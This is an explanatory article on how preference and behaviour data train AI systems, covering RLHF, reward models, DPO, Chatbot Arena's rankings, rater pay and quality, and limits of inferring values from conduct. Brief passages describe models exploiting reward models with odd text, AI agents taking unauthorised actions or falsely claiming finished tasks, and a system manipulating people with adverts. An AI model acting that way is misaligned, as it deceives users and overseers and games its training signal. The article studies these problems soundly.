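# Human preference and behaviour data gathered at scale for AI alignment

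## What are preference and behaviour data, and how does an AI system learn from them?

Preference data are records of which of several outputs a person judged best, or how highly the person rated one. Behaviour data are records of what people did with a system's output, such as copying it, editing it, asking again or giving up. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems gather both from large numbers of people and use them in training, so that the system more often responds in ways people approve of. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

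A preference record can begin with someone asking a chatbot how to sleep better and seeing two answers side by side. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) includes such a pair. One answer is a single sentence advising a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a small plan with headings, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day and a note about seeing a clinician if the trouble lasts. If the user clicks on the plan, the developer stores the question, both answers and the user's choice, and can use that record as a training example. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice. The user may have wanted detail, or the layout may have looked trustworthy.

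A user's click on one of the answers shown on the screen (the candidate set) is a choice, which is a single event. A preference is a more lasting tendency to rank one kind of answer above another. A choice is evidence of a preference, though an accidental click leaves the same record. A value is something the person cares about and could give as a reason, such as accurate health advice or not wasting time. Behaviour is whatever people do, whether or not anyone has asked for their judgement. For example, a user might pick an answer containing a plan and then follow none of it. A developer who wants to infer preferences from such behaviour has to assume something about how the two are connected.

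Engineers also use "value" in a technical sense. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert notes that researchers writing about RLHF sometimes conflate the two senses. Value learning, the attempt to infer from evidence what people want or care about, uses the word in its ordinary sense.

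### Why designers infer goals from people

Learning from preferences is useful when a goal is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its designer would need a reward function, a rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score, but it is unclear how to define "clean" using camera pixels and joint angles. An approximate reward function often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Writing is even harder to score. When Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, no answer key could settle which poem was better, although most readers will have an opinion.

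In some cases, a system can learn from human demonstrations, either by copying them or by inferring the goal behind them (inverse reinforcement learning). But people cannot demonstrate everything they can recognise. For example, a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's is hard to control by hand. Having a person score every attempt is also impractical, because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict human judgements and used it for most of the scoring. A model that predicts human approval in this way is now called a reward model.

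Their experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. Most of the tasks took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons, though the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function for that movement by hand.

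Learning from human scores was already an established idea in 2017, but the scale was new. Over the next few years, researchers applied the method to language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. They started with narrow tasks such as summarising, and in 2022 OpenAI used the method to train models to follow general instructions.

### From a prompt to a tuned system

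InstructGPT remains the standard illustration of the pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a web page but had no particular tendency to do what a user asked. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them so that the model's answers would be worth ranking in the next step.

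The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts, which came from the contractors and from customers who typed requests into OpenAI's test interface. For each prompt, the model generated between four and nine answers, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. A contributor is anyone whose judgement or conduct enters the data, whether or not they were asked, and a rater is a contributor who was asked to judge outputs. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

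Ouyang and colleagues then built a reward model. They took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to produce a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training raised the number for the answer a rater preferred and lowered it for the other. The model picked the same answer as the raters it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the same answer as groups of raters whose judgements it had never seen 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, about 73%.

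In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made the language model more likely to produce answers that scored well. People influenced this stage only through the reward model, which is why the quality of their comparisons matters so much. The training objective also penalised the language model for drifting away from the earlier, imitation-trained model. A reward model is accurate only for the sort of text that people rated, so without the penalty the system could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved system and repeat the process.

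Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of cases. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the 175-billion-parameter original. Plain GPT-3 was easy to beat because nobody had trained it to follow instructions, and the figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave it worked examples in the prompt. That is still a large effect for a fairly small amount of human labour. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers and paying clients often decide which values raters should put first.

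### The Bradley–Terry model

A rater gives a verdict, and the reward model needs a number. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other in the same way.

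Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 of them pick A. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 2.7, which is about 1.0. Putting that gap back into the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 would correspond to 88 people in 100 picking A, and a gap of 3 to 95. Scores of 4 and 3 predict exactly the same votes as scores of 104 and 103 because only the gap matters, so a reward of 4 shows how good an answer is only relative to another answer.

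Training finds such gaps by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to reduce its average penalty over the recorded comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the 73–27 split, the average penalty is 0.69 if the model scores A and B equally, and 0.58 if the gap is 1. At a gap of 3 it rises to 0.86, because the model gives too low a probability to the 27 minority votes. The average is lowest when the gap matches the vote. A real training set seldom holds a hundred votes on one pair, but the reward model uses the same parameters to score every text, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to similar answers.

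The formula carries assumptions with it. Each answer to a prompt has one score, on one scale that everybody shares. Choices depart from the scores only through random noise, and the noise in one comparison is independent of the noise in the next. Raters are interchangeable: 73 votes from 100 different people count the same as 73 choices by one person who faced the pair 100 times. (People whose scales really differ pose a problem of combining judgements, which the formula leaves aside.)

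Researchers adjust the noise term. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted share for A can never exceed 95%, and the same 73 votes imply a score gap of about 1.1. The gap therefore depends partly on the designer's assumptions about raters.

### Direct preference optimisation

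Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and can be unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. DPO starts from the same objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. A constant β sets the weight of this penalty.

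Mathematicians already knew the ideal solution to that problem. It is a language model that takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation around and wrote the reward in terms of the model:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the reference model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

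The last term is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and the term cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The remaining expression contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Training can then directly raise the probability of preferred answers and lower that of rejected ones, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

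If β is 0.1, the implied score gap of 1.0 for the 73–27 pair requires the odds of A against B to be e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times what they are under the reference model. Small changes to each word can produce most of this increase, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. In a 200-word answer, raising the probability of each word by about 5% makes the whole answer about 17,000 times more likely.

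In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard reinforcement learning at summarising and at answering single questions. Developers took a while to get good results from it, and Lambert attributes the breakthrough in late 2023 to the discovery that a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) worked. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning, meaning any training that makes preferred outputs more likely. They use the same human comparisons and, in their usual forms, rely on the same Bradley–Terry assumptions.

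### Human, AI and automatic feedback in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback. When a task has a checkable result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, developers automatically reward the system for getting it right. This technique, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has taken a fast-growing share of training effort since late 2024. For many other tasks, a second language model compares the answers in place of a person, often using written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 was the first documented large-scale use of this method. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but prone to systematic errors, which the system then learns during training.

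By Lambert's account, AI models now write most example answers, while people still supply the ground truth for tests and the labels on the hardest problems. The division of labour is less settled for preference data. Academic studies find that AI comparisons do about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Nvidia has used both kinds in published training recipes. The final stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, combined problems that have checkable answers with reward models for general preferences. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training, so any account of the whole industry, including Lambert's, relies on information from more open developers.

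AI systems also learn from human comparisons indirectly, through rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a model or a person uses to score an answer. If a user asks for five museum artefacts, one criterion might be that the answer names exactly five. Language models now write many rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a system for questions without checkable answers, in which one model writes the rubric, another uses it to judge answers, and both learn from pairs of answers with a recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. The rubric-writing model receives a reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.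 It also receives rewards based on a format check and an AI judge's assessment of the rubric's quality. Its rubrics are then used to score reports that no person has compared.

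## How are judgements collected from thousands of people?

InstructGPT had only about 40 raters, so the researchers could answer their questions in a shared chat room. Other projects collect judgements from thousands of people whom the researchers never meet. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors vote on which of two answers is better. By January 2024 the site had collected about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 people, fewer than three each. The same paper reports that an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness holds about 339,000 conversations from 143 people, or roughly 2,400 each. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 461,292 quality ratings from some 13,500 volunteers, about 34 each.

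A rater who makes 2,400 judgements can learn detailed instructions, and the developer can check the work. Neither is practical when each person casts only three votes, but then no single person's taste has much effect on the data.

Developers also use open crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone who registers can take on short tasks. Survey companies offer panels of people whose backgrounds the companies already know. The PRISM dataset, for example, links each person's ratings to a questionnaire about that person.

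| Channel | Who takes part | What they do | Reward | Example of scale | What the developer knows about each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted raters | Freelancers who pass a test | Rank answers and flag faults under long instructions | Wages, by the hour or by the task | InstructGPT: about 40 people, 33,000 prompts | Identity and test results |
| Open crowd platforms | Anyone who registers | Short, repeatable tasks | A small fee per task | Depends on the budget | A worker number and a record of past work |
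| Survey panels | People chosen to resemble a population | Rate answers and fill in a questionnaire | A fee per survey | Often hundreds or thousands of people | Age, sex, country and often opinions |
| Volunteers | Enthusiasts | Write, label and rank messages | Points and a place on a leaderboard | OpenAssistant: 13,500 people, 461,292 ratings | Activity on the site |
| Public comparison sites | Any visitor | Vote between two answers to their own question | Free use of the models | Chatbot Arena: 240,000 votes by January 2024 | Very little |

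### InstructGPT's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found their raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data. To screen candidates, the researchers labelled a set of texts themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but the researchers made the final selection subjectively. A test like this selects people who already share the researchers' judgement, as well as people who are careful.

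Before ranking the answers to a prompt, a rater gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained invented facts or harmful advice. The researchers dropped an early question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because raters had to guess how someone might use it.

Raters were told to favour answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but those aims can conflict. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages. For borderline cases in the evaluations, raters were to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They also had to infer from the prompt alone what a customer wanted,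 and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have guessed wrong.

The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test didn't obviously increase agreement. Of the nineteen raters who answered a voluntary survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

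Even a team of this size can be less varied than its headcount suggests. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on answering questions with a web browser, reports that five of its 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to the companies' private datasets. Volunteers wrote both the users' questions and the assistant's replies. The website broke each conversation into small tasks, so that even someone who left after a few minutes had produced something usable. One person wrote an opening prompt, others checked it for spam, others wrote competing replies, and others ranked those replies or rated them for qualities such as humour and politeness.

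People liked writing opening prompts so much that the site had to run a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the released dataset, 52,159 contained only an opening prompt. Just 10,968 were complete, though these held more than half of all messages.

Volunteers earned points instead of pay. They got some for finishing a task and more if other volunteers later ranked their reply highly, and they lost points if others marked it as spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users who had received the most complaints and negative labels. Because these incentives reward people for writing what other volunteers like, it matters who the volunteers were. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% were male and the median age was 26, but these figures come from a survey of 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, recruited through the project's chat server.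 They also warn that a small number of heavy users contributed a large share of the data.

OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other people, whereas InstructGPT's raters had compared answers written by a model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why reinforcement learning on the volunteers' rankings improved only some test results.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

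A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and gets answers from two models, whose names the site hides until the visitor votes. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The site filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker. In another mode, visitors choose the models themselves, but LMArena (now Arena), the company behind the site, leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

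Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes together, because counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The formula gives each model one score, whereas in a reward model each answer has its own. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so Arena weights each vote to correct for how often its pair came up. It also adjusts the ratings for style by adding terms to the formula for features of the answers.

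On the published scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1. The general rule is:

lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

A 73–27 split in the votes corresponds to a lead of 173 points. A 20-point lead means only 53 expected wins in 100, though it can look decisive on a leaderboard.

The formula can also compare models that have never been matched against each other. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%. Each lead equals about 70 points, so A should lead C by about 141 points and win 69% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that this assumes a chain of matchups connects every model to every other and that the votes are an unbiased sample.

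A thousand votes on an evenly matched pair are enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 20 rating points. Chiang and colleagues account for this uncertainty by lowering a model's rank one place for each rival whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Ties are therefore common on sites of this kind. In March 2026, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a competing site, had between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes for each listed model, and three models shared third place.

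To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a random sample of 160 battles again, without knowing which models wrote the answers. Voters agreed with the students 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. That is respectable for anonymous voters, but it doesn't make them representative, since Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers. The public vote data contain no voter identities, so outside researchers can't tell how many votes one person cast.

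LMArena's leaderboard policy also lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model under codenames, each until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* summarises the case against this practice. Meta tested at least 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and in an experiment, entering ten near-identical variants could raise a model's best score by about 100 points, equivalent to winning 64% of votes against an equal model. Part of such a gain is luck, because the highest of ten noisy measurements is usually too high. LMArena disputes the criticism. Under its policy, a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. Those votes should remove the luck, but the company can still choose the variant that voters liked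 best.

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a business and has raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report from autumn 2026. Arena claims tens of millions of visitors a month. In January, LMArena (2026) reported 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month, but none of these figures is a count of votes.

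Arena makes its money by selling detailed evaluations to AI companies whose products it ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue from this service passed $30 million in December 2025 and had reached $100 million by June 2026. Arena recently added a preliminary alignment ranking, which covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. Visitors could easily miss these faults when comparing two answers.

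### Checking judgements when nobody has the answer key

Developers can rarely review every judgement, so they test the people who make them. For *WebGPT*, candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also judged about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every contractor, and monitored how often the contractors agreed with the researchers and with one another. On crowd platforms, developers use a cheaper method, hiding a few questions with known answers among the ordinary ones.

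Another approach is to ask several people the same question. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time. The majority of three raters is then right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five raters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Going from one rater to three triples the cost and raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and adding two more raises it by about another 5.

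This arithmetic works only if the raters make their mistakes independently. If the same confident falsehood fools all three, asking three is no better than asking one. There also has to be a right answer. If 60% of people prefer one poem and 40% the other, a panel of 101 would pick the more popular poem about 98% of the time, and a developer who stores only the panel's choice keeps no record of the 40%.

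Agreement rates alone also can't distinguish rater error from differences in taste. Two raters who are each right with probability p, and whose errors are independent, agree on a two-way choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under this model, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. But the same rate would appear if nobody made mistakes and people's tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair.

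Some agreement is also down to chance. Two people who answer "no" to 95% of questions at random will agree about 90% of the time. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. If chance agreement is 50%, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.45.

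A simple majority vote gives good and bad raters equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts. It then counts how often each rater gives each label to items provisionally labelled A, and to items provisionally labelled B. It uses these error rates to recalculate the probabilities of the true labels, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats the two calculations until the estimates stabilise.

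Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the good rater picks A and the others pick B, a majority vote returns B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the Dawid–Skene method gives A an 80% chance.

The method can estimate those accuracies without an answer key. The good rater will agree with each of the others 58% of the time, while the other two will agree with each other only 52% of the time. If errors are independent and equally common in both directions, and everyone does better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% fit that pattern. The estimates can again be wrong if errors are not independent. If the two poor raters both favour whichever answer is longer, they will often agree with each other, and the method will wrongly rate them as the reliable ones.

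Arena can't easily plant test questions because its visitors write their own. Chiang and colleagues instead looked for visitors whose votes were improbable given earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried this on 25 visitors who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary ones. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure appears to be the share of flagged visitors who were abnormal (13 of 14 at the stricter setting). The test caught only 13 of the 25 abnormal visitors. Deliberate vote rigging would be harder to detect, since a competent attacker would avoid such obviously abnormal prompts.

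### Specialist raters, pay and time limits

As models have improved, developers have turned to specialists, because an untrained rater can say which holiday plan looks better but not which proof is correct. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes a network of brokers, including Mercor, Surge and Outlier, that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to AI companies. An AI avatar interviews applicants by video, and Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of them. Mercor's annualised gross revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June 2026.

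Specialists often do more than choose between answers. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how a friend produced mathematics data for Scale AI's platform Outlier. The friend wrote a problem with a single final answer, and a model tried to construct the reasoning that led to it. He corrected the first wrong line and let the model continue, usually repeating this three or four times before the whole argument was correct. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem.

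The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but about half the tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the model solved a problem quickly, he earned nothing for the time he spent on it. That rule encourages people to find hard problems, but it also pays them for problems with a mistake in the official answer, since the model will struggle with those too. The reviewers who are supposed to catch such mistakes earn half the advertised rate.

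Workers often complain about time. One communications specialist told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her final two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing guidelines. If a rubric changes halfway through a project, the earlier and later labels reflect different standards, and a reward model trained on both cannot account for the difference.

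AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. A worker who earns the median wage for the median 29 paid hours a week and waits another three hours unpaid effectively earns about $13.60 an hour. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training.

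The 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the tasks repetitive. *WebGPT* paid by the hour, which removes the financial reward for rushing. But Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included unpaid waiting time and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge AI faces a class action that alleges wage theft.

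The effect of these conditions on the labels is much harder to establish. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that time pressure and poor training make AI systems riskier, and a worker who loses pay by running over the time limit has an obvious reason to skip a fact-check. But their evidence comes from workers' reports and doesn't compare labels made under different time limits.

Chatbot Arena offers some indirect evidence. The graduate students who rejudged its battles had a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each one. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 87–89% of cases, compared with 81% for the original visitors. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the visitors' extra disagreement with the students to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. The students may also have been more expert than the visitors, so the gap can't be attributed to time alone. A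 developer could test the effect of time fairly cheaply by giving the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups of raters and rushing one group.

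## What can be learned from records of what people do?

Most people who use an AI system never rate an answer, but their use still leaves records of what they do. These records are plentiful and nearly free, and they come from people using the system for their own purposes. However, they are harder to interpret than ratings, because the developer has to infer what each person was trying to achieve.

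### Inferring goals from conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning formalises that inference as the problem of finding a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

Someone who walks round a rug when crossing a room presumably has a reason, if they are good at getting what they want. They might be worried about dirt or slipping, or they might like the view from the window side. Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because then every route is equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Watching the same person in other rooms also helps. If they walk round a rug in a room with no windows,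 the view can't be the reason.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extended this reasoning to many other kinds of behaviour. It treats anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so they presumably preferred an idle robot to whatever it was about to do. Shoes lined up by a door suggest somebody wanted them that way, since leaving them in a heap would have been easier.

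What an observer can learn from a choice depends on the options the person had. If a person compares two routes to a door, only one of which crosses a rug, their choice may show how they feel about crossing the rug, but it can't show whether they want to reach the door, since both routes end there. If they walk the route themselves, they could have gone anywhere, so reaching the door is also evidence that they wanted to get there.

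Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who wrongly guesses which options a person had may infer the wrong reward. This is a practical problem for product records. When a programmer keeps an edit that an AI system suggested, the alternative may have been to delete it or to spend twenty minutes writing a replacement. In the second case, keeping the edit shows only that the programmer preferred it to twenty minutes of work.

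### The noisy-choice model

People don't always choose what is best for them, so researchers usually assume that better options are merely more likely:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) / the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The constant β describes how consistently the person picks high-value options. (It is unrelated to the β in DPO.) When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they pick the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula describes someone who settles for a good enough option, with a lower β for someone who settles for less.

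With two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap multiplied by β. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1, which is a fixed assumption about how consistent raters are.

Suppose someone picks A over B 62% of the time. By the formula, β times the value gap is then about 0.5. The gap could be 1 with a β of 0.5, if the person cares a fair amount but chooses carelessly. It could equally be 0.5 with a β of 1, if the person cares half as much but is twice as consistent. A thousand more choices between A and B would give a more precise estimate of the product but wouldn't separate its two factors.

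This is harmless if β stays constant. If the same person picks C over D 73% of the time, the product is about 1.0, so the gap between C and D is twice the gap between A and B. It causes problems when a developer compares people or situations, because β may differ between them. If one user splits 62–38 and another 73–27, the second may have a stronger preference or may have been paying more attention.

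*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning some choices whose values the researchers already know. Researchers might offer people two sums of money and count how often people take the smaller one. They would then have to assume that the same β applies when those people compare poems.

Overestimating β is particularly harmful, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Suppose an observer is unsure whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, and then sees the person choose A. With a β of 0.5, that choice multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.6. With a β of 5, it multiplies them by about 148, so the observer can become nearly certain that A is better even if the person chose it by mistake.

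*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving each comparison its own β, based on how reliable that judgement is likely to be. An unreliable comparison then has less influence on the reward model. The developer still has to estimate reliability, and can't do so from the choices alone.

### Why conduct alone can't settle what people want

A lower β allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn about a person whose rationality is unknown. It describes the person with a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns those wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

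Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour. Someone who eats breakfast every morning may want breakfast and act sensibly, may want to avoid it and always do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing and act out of habit. These explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so further observation cannot distinguish them.

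Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a program that does this needs only a few more lines to add that the person wants exactly whatever they do, or that they want nothing. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the explanation that someone is sensible and wants breakfast is about as simple as the explanation that they are perverse and hate it.

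A realistic explanation needs much more detail. In one experiment on anchoring (the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of the effect, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic explanation to be longer than the absurd ones. They argue for this but do not prove it, and their formal results also assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

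Guessing a person's reward function wrongly can lead to a large loss. Whatever an AI system does without knowing the reward function, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

One of their examples shows what sort of evidence might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

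If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether the code estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, that would require knowing which brain activity represents which estimate. An observer could instead watch how she plays when she has seen Bob's cards, but would have to assume that people usually choose what they want when they know the outcome. The observer could also ask Alice what she wants, but would have to assume that she is honest and knows the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People share many of them, which is why they often agree about who is behaving irrationally.

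The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without such assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions have to be strong. The noisy-choice model already excludes the person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that, with an estimated β, the model can approximate many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. But a low β can only make an observer give a choice less weight. If someone means to stop reading at eleven every night and always reads until one, no positive β will lead the observer to conclude that the person would rather be asleep.

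An AI system may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they love the products. In their formal model, a system that maximises expected reward can increase that reward by pushing people towards goals that are easier to satisfy, even if it assigns a low probability to those being their real goals.

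### Training on follow-up messages

Chat logs have an advantage over records of silent behaviour because users often say what was wrong. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% moved on to a new request. Another 26.5% retried a request with feedback or clarification, such as asking for more detail. Nearly 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

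Feedback therefore outnumbered praise by about 21 to 1. Satisfied users have little reason to reply, so this ratio doesn't show that nearly all the answers were bad. But users who have given up on the system may not reply either, and the two cases look the same in the log.

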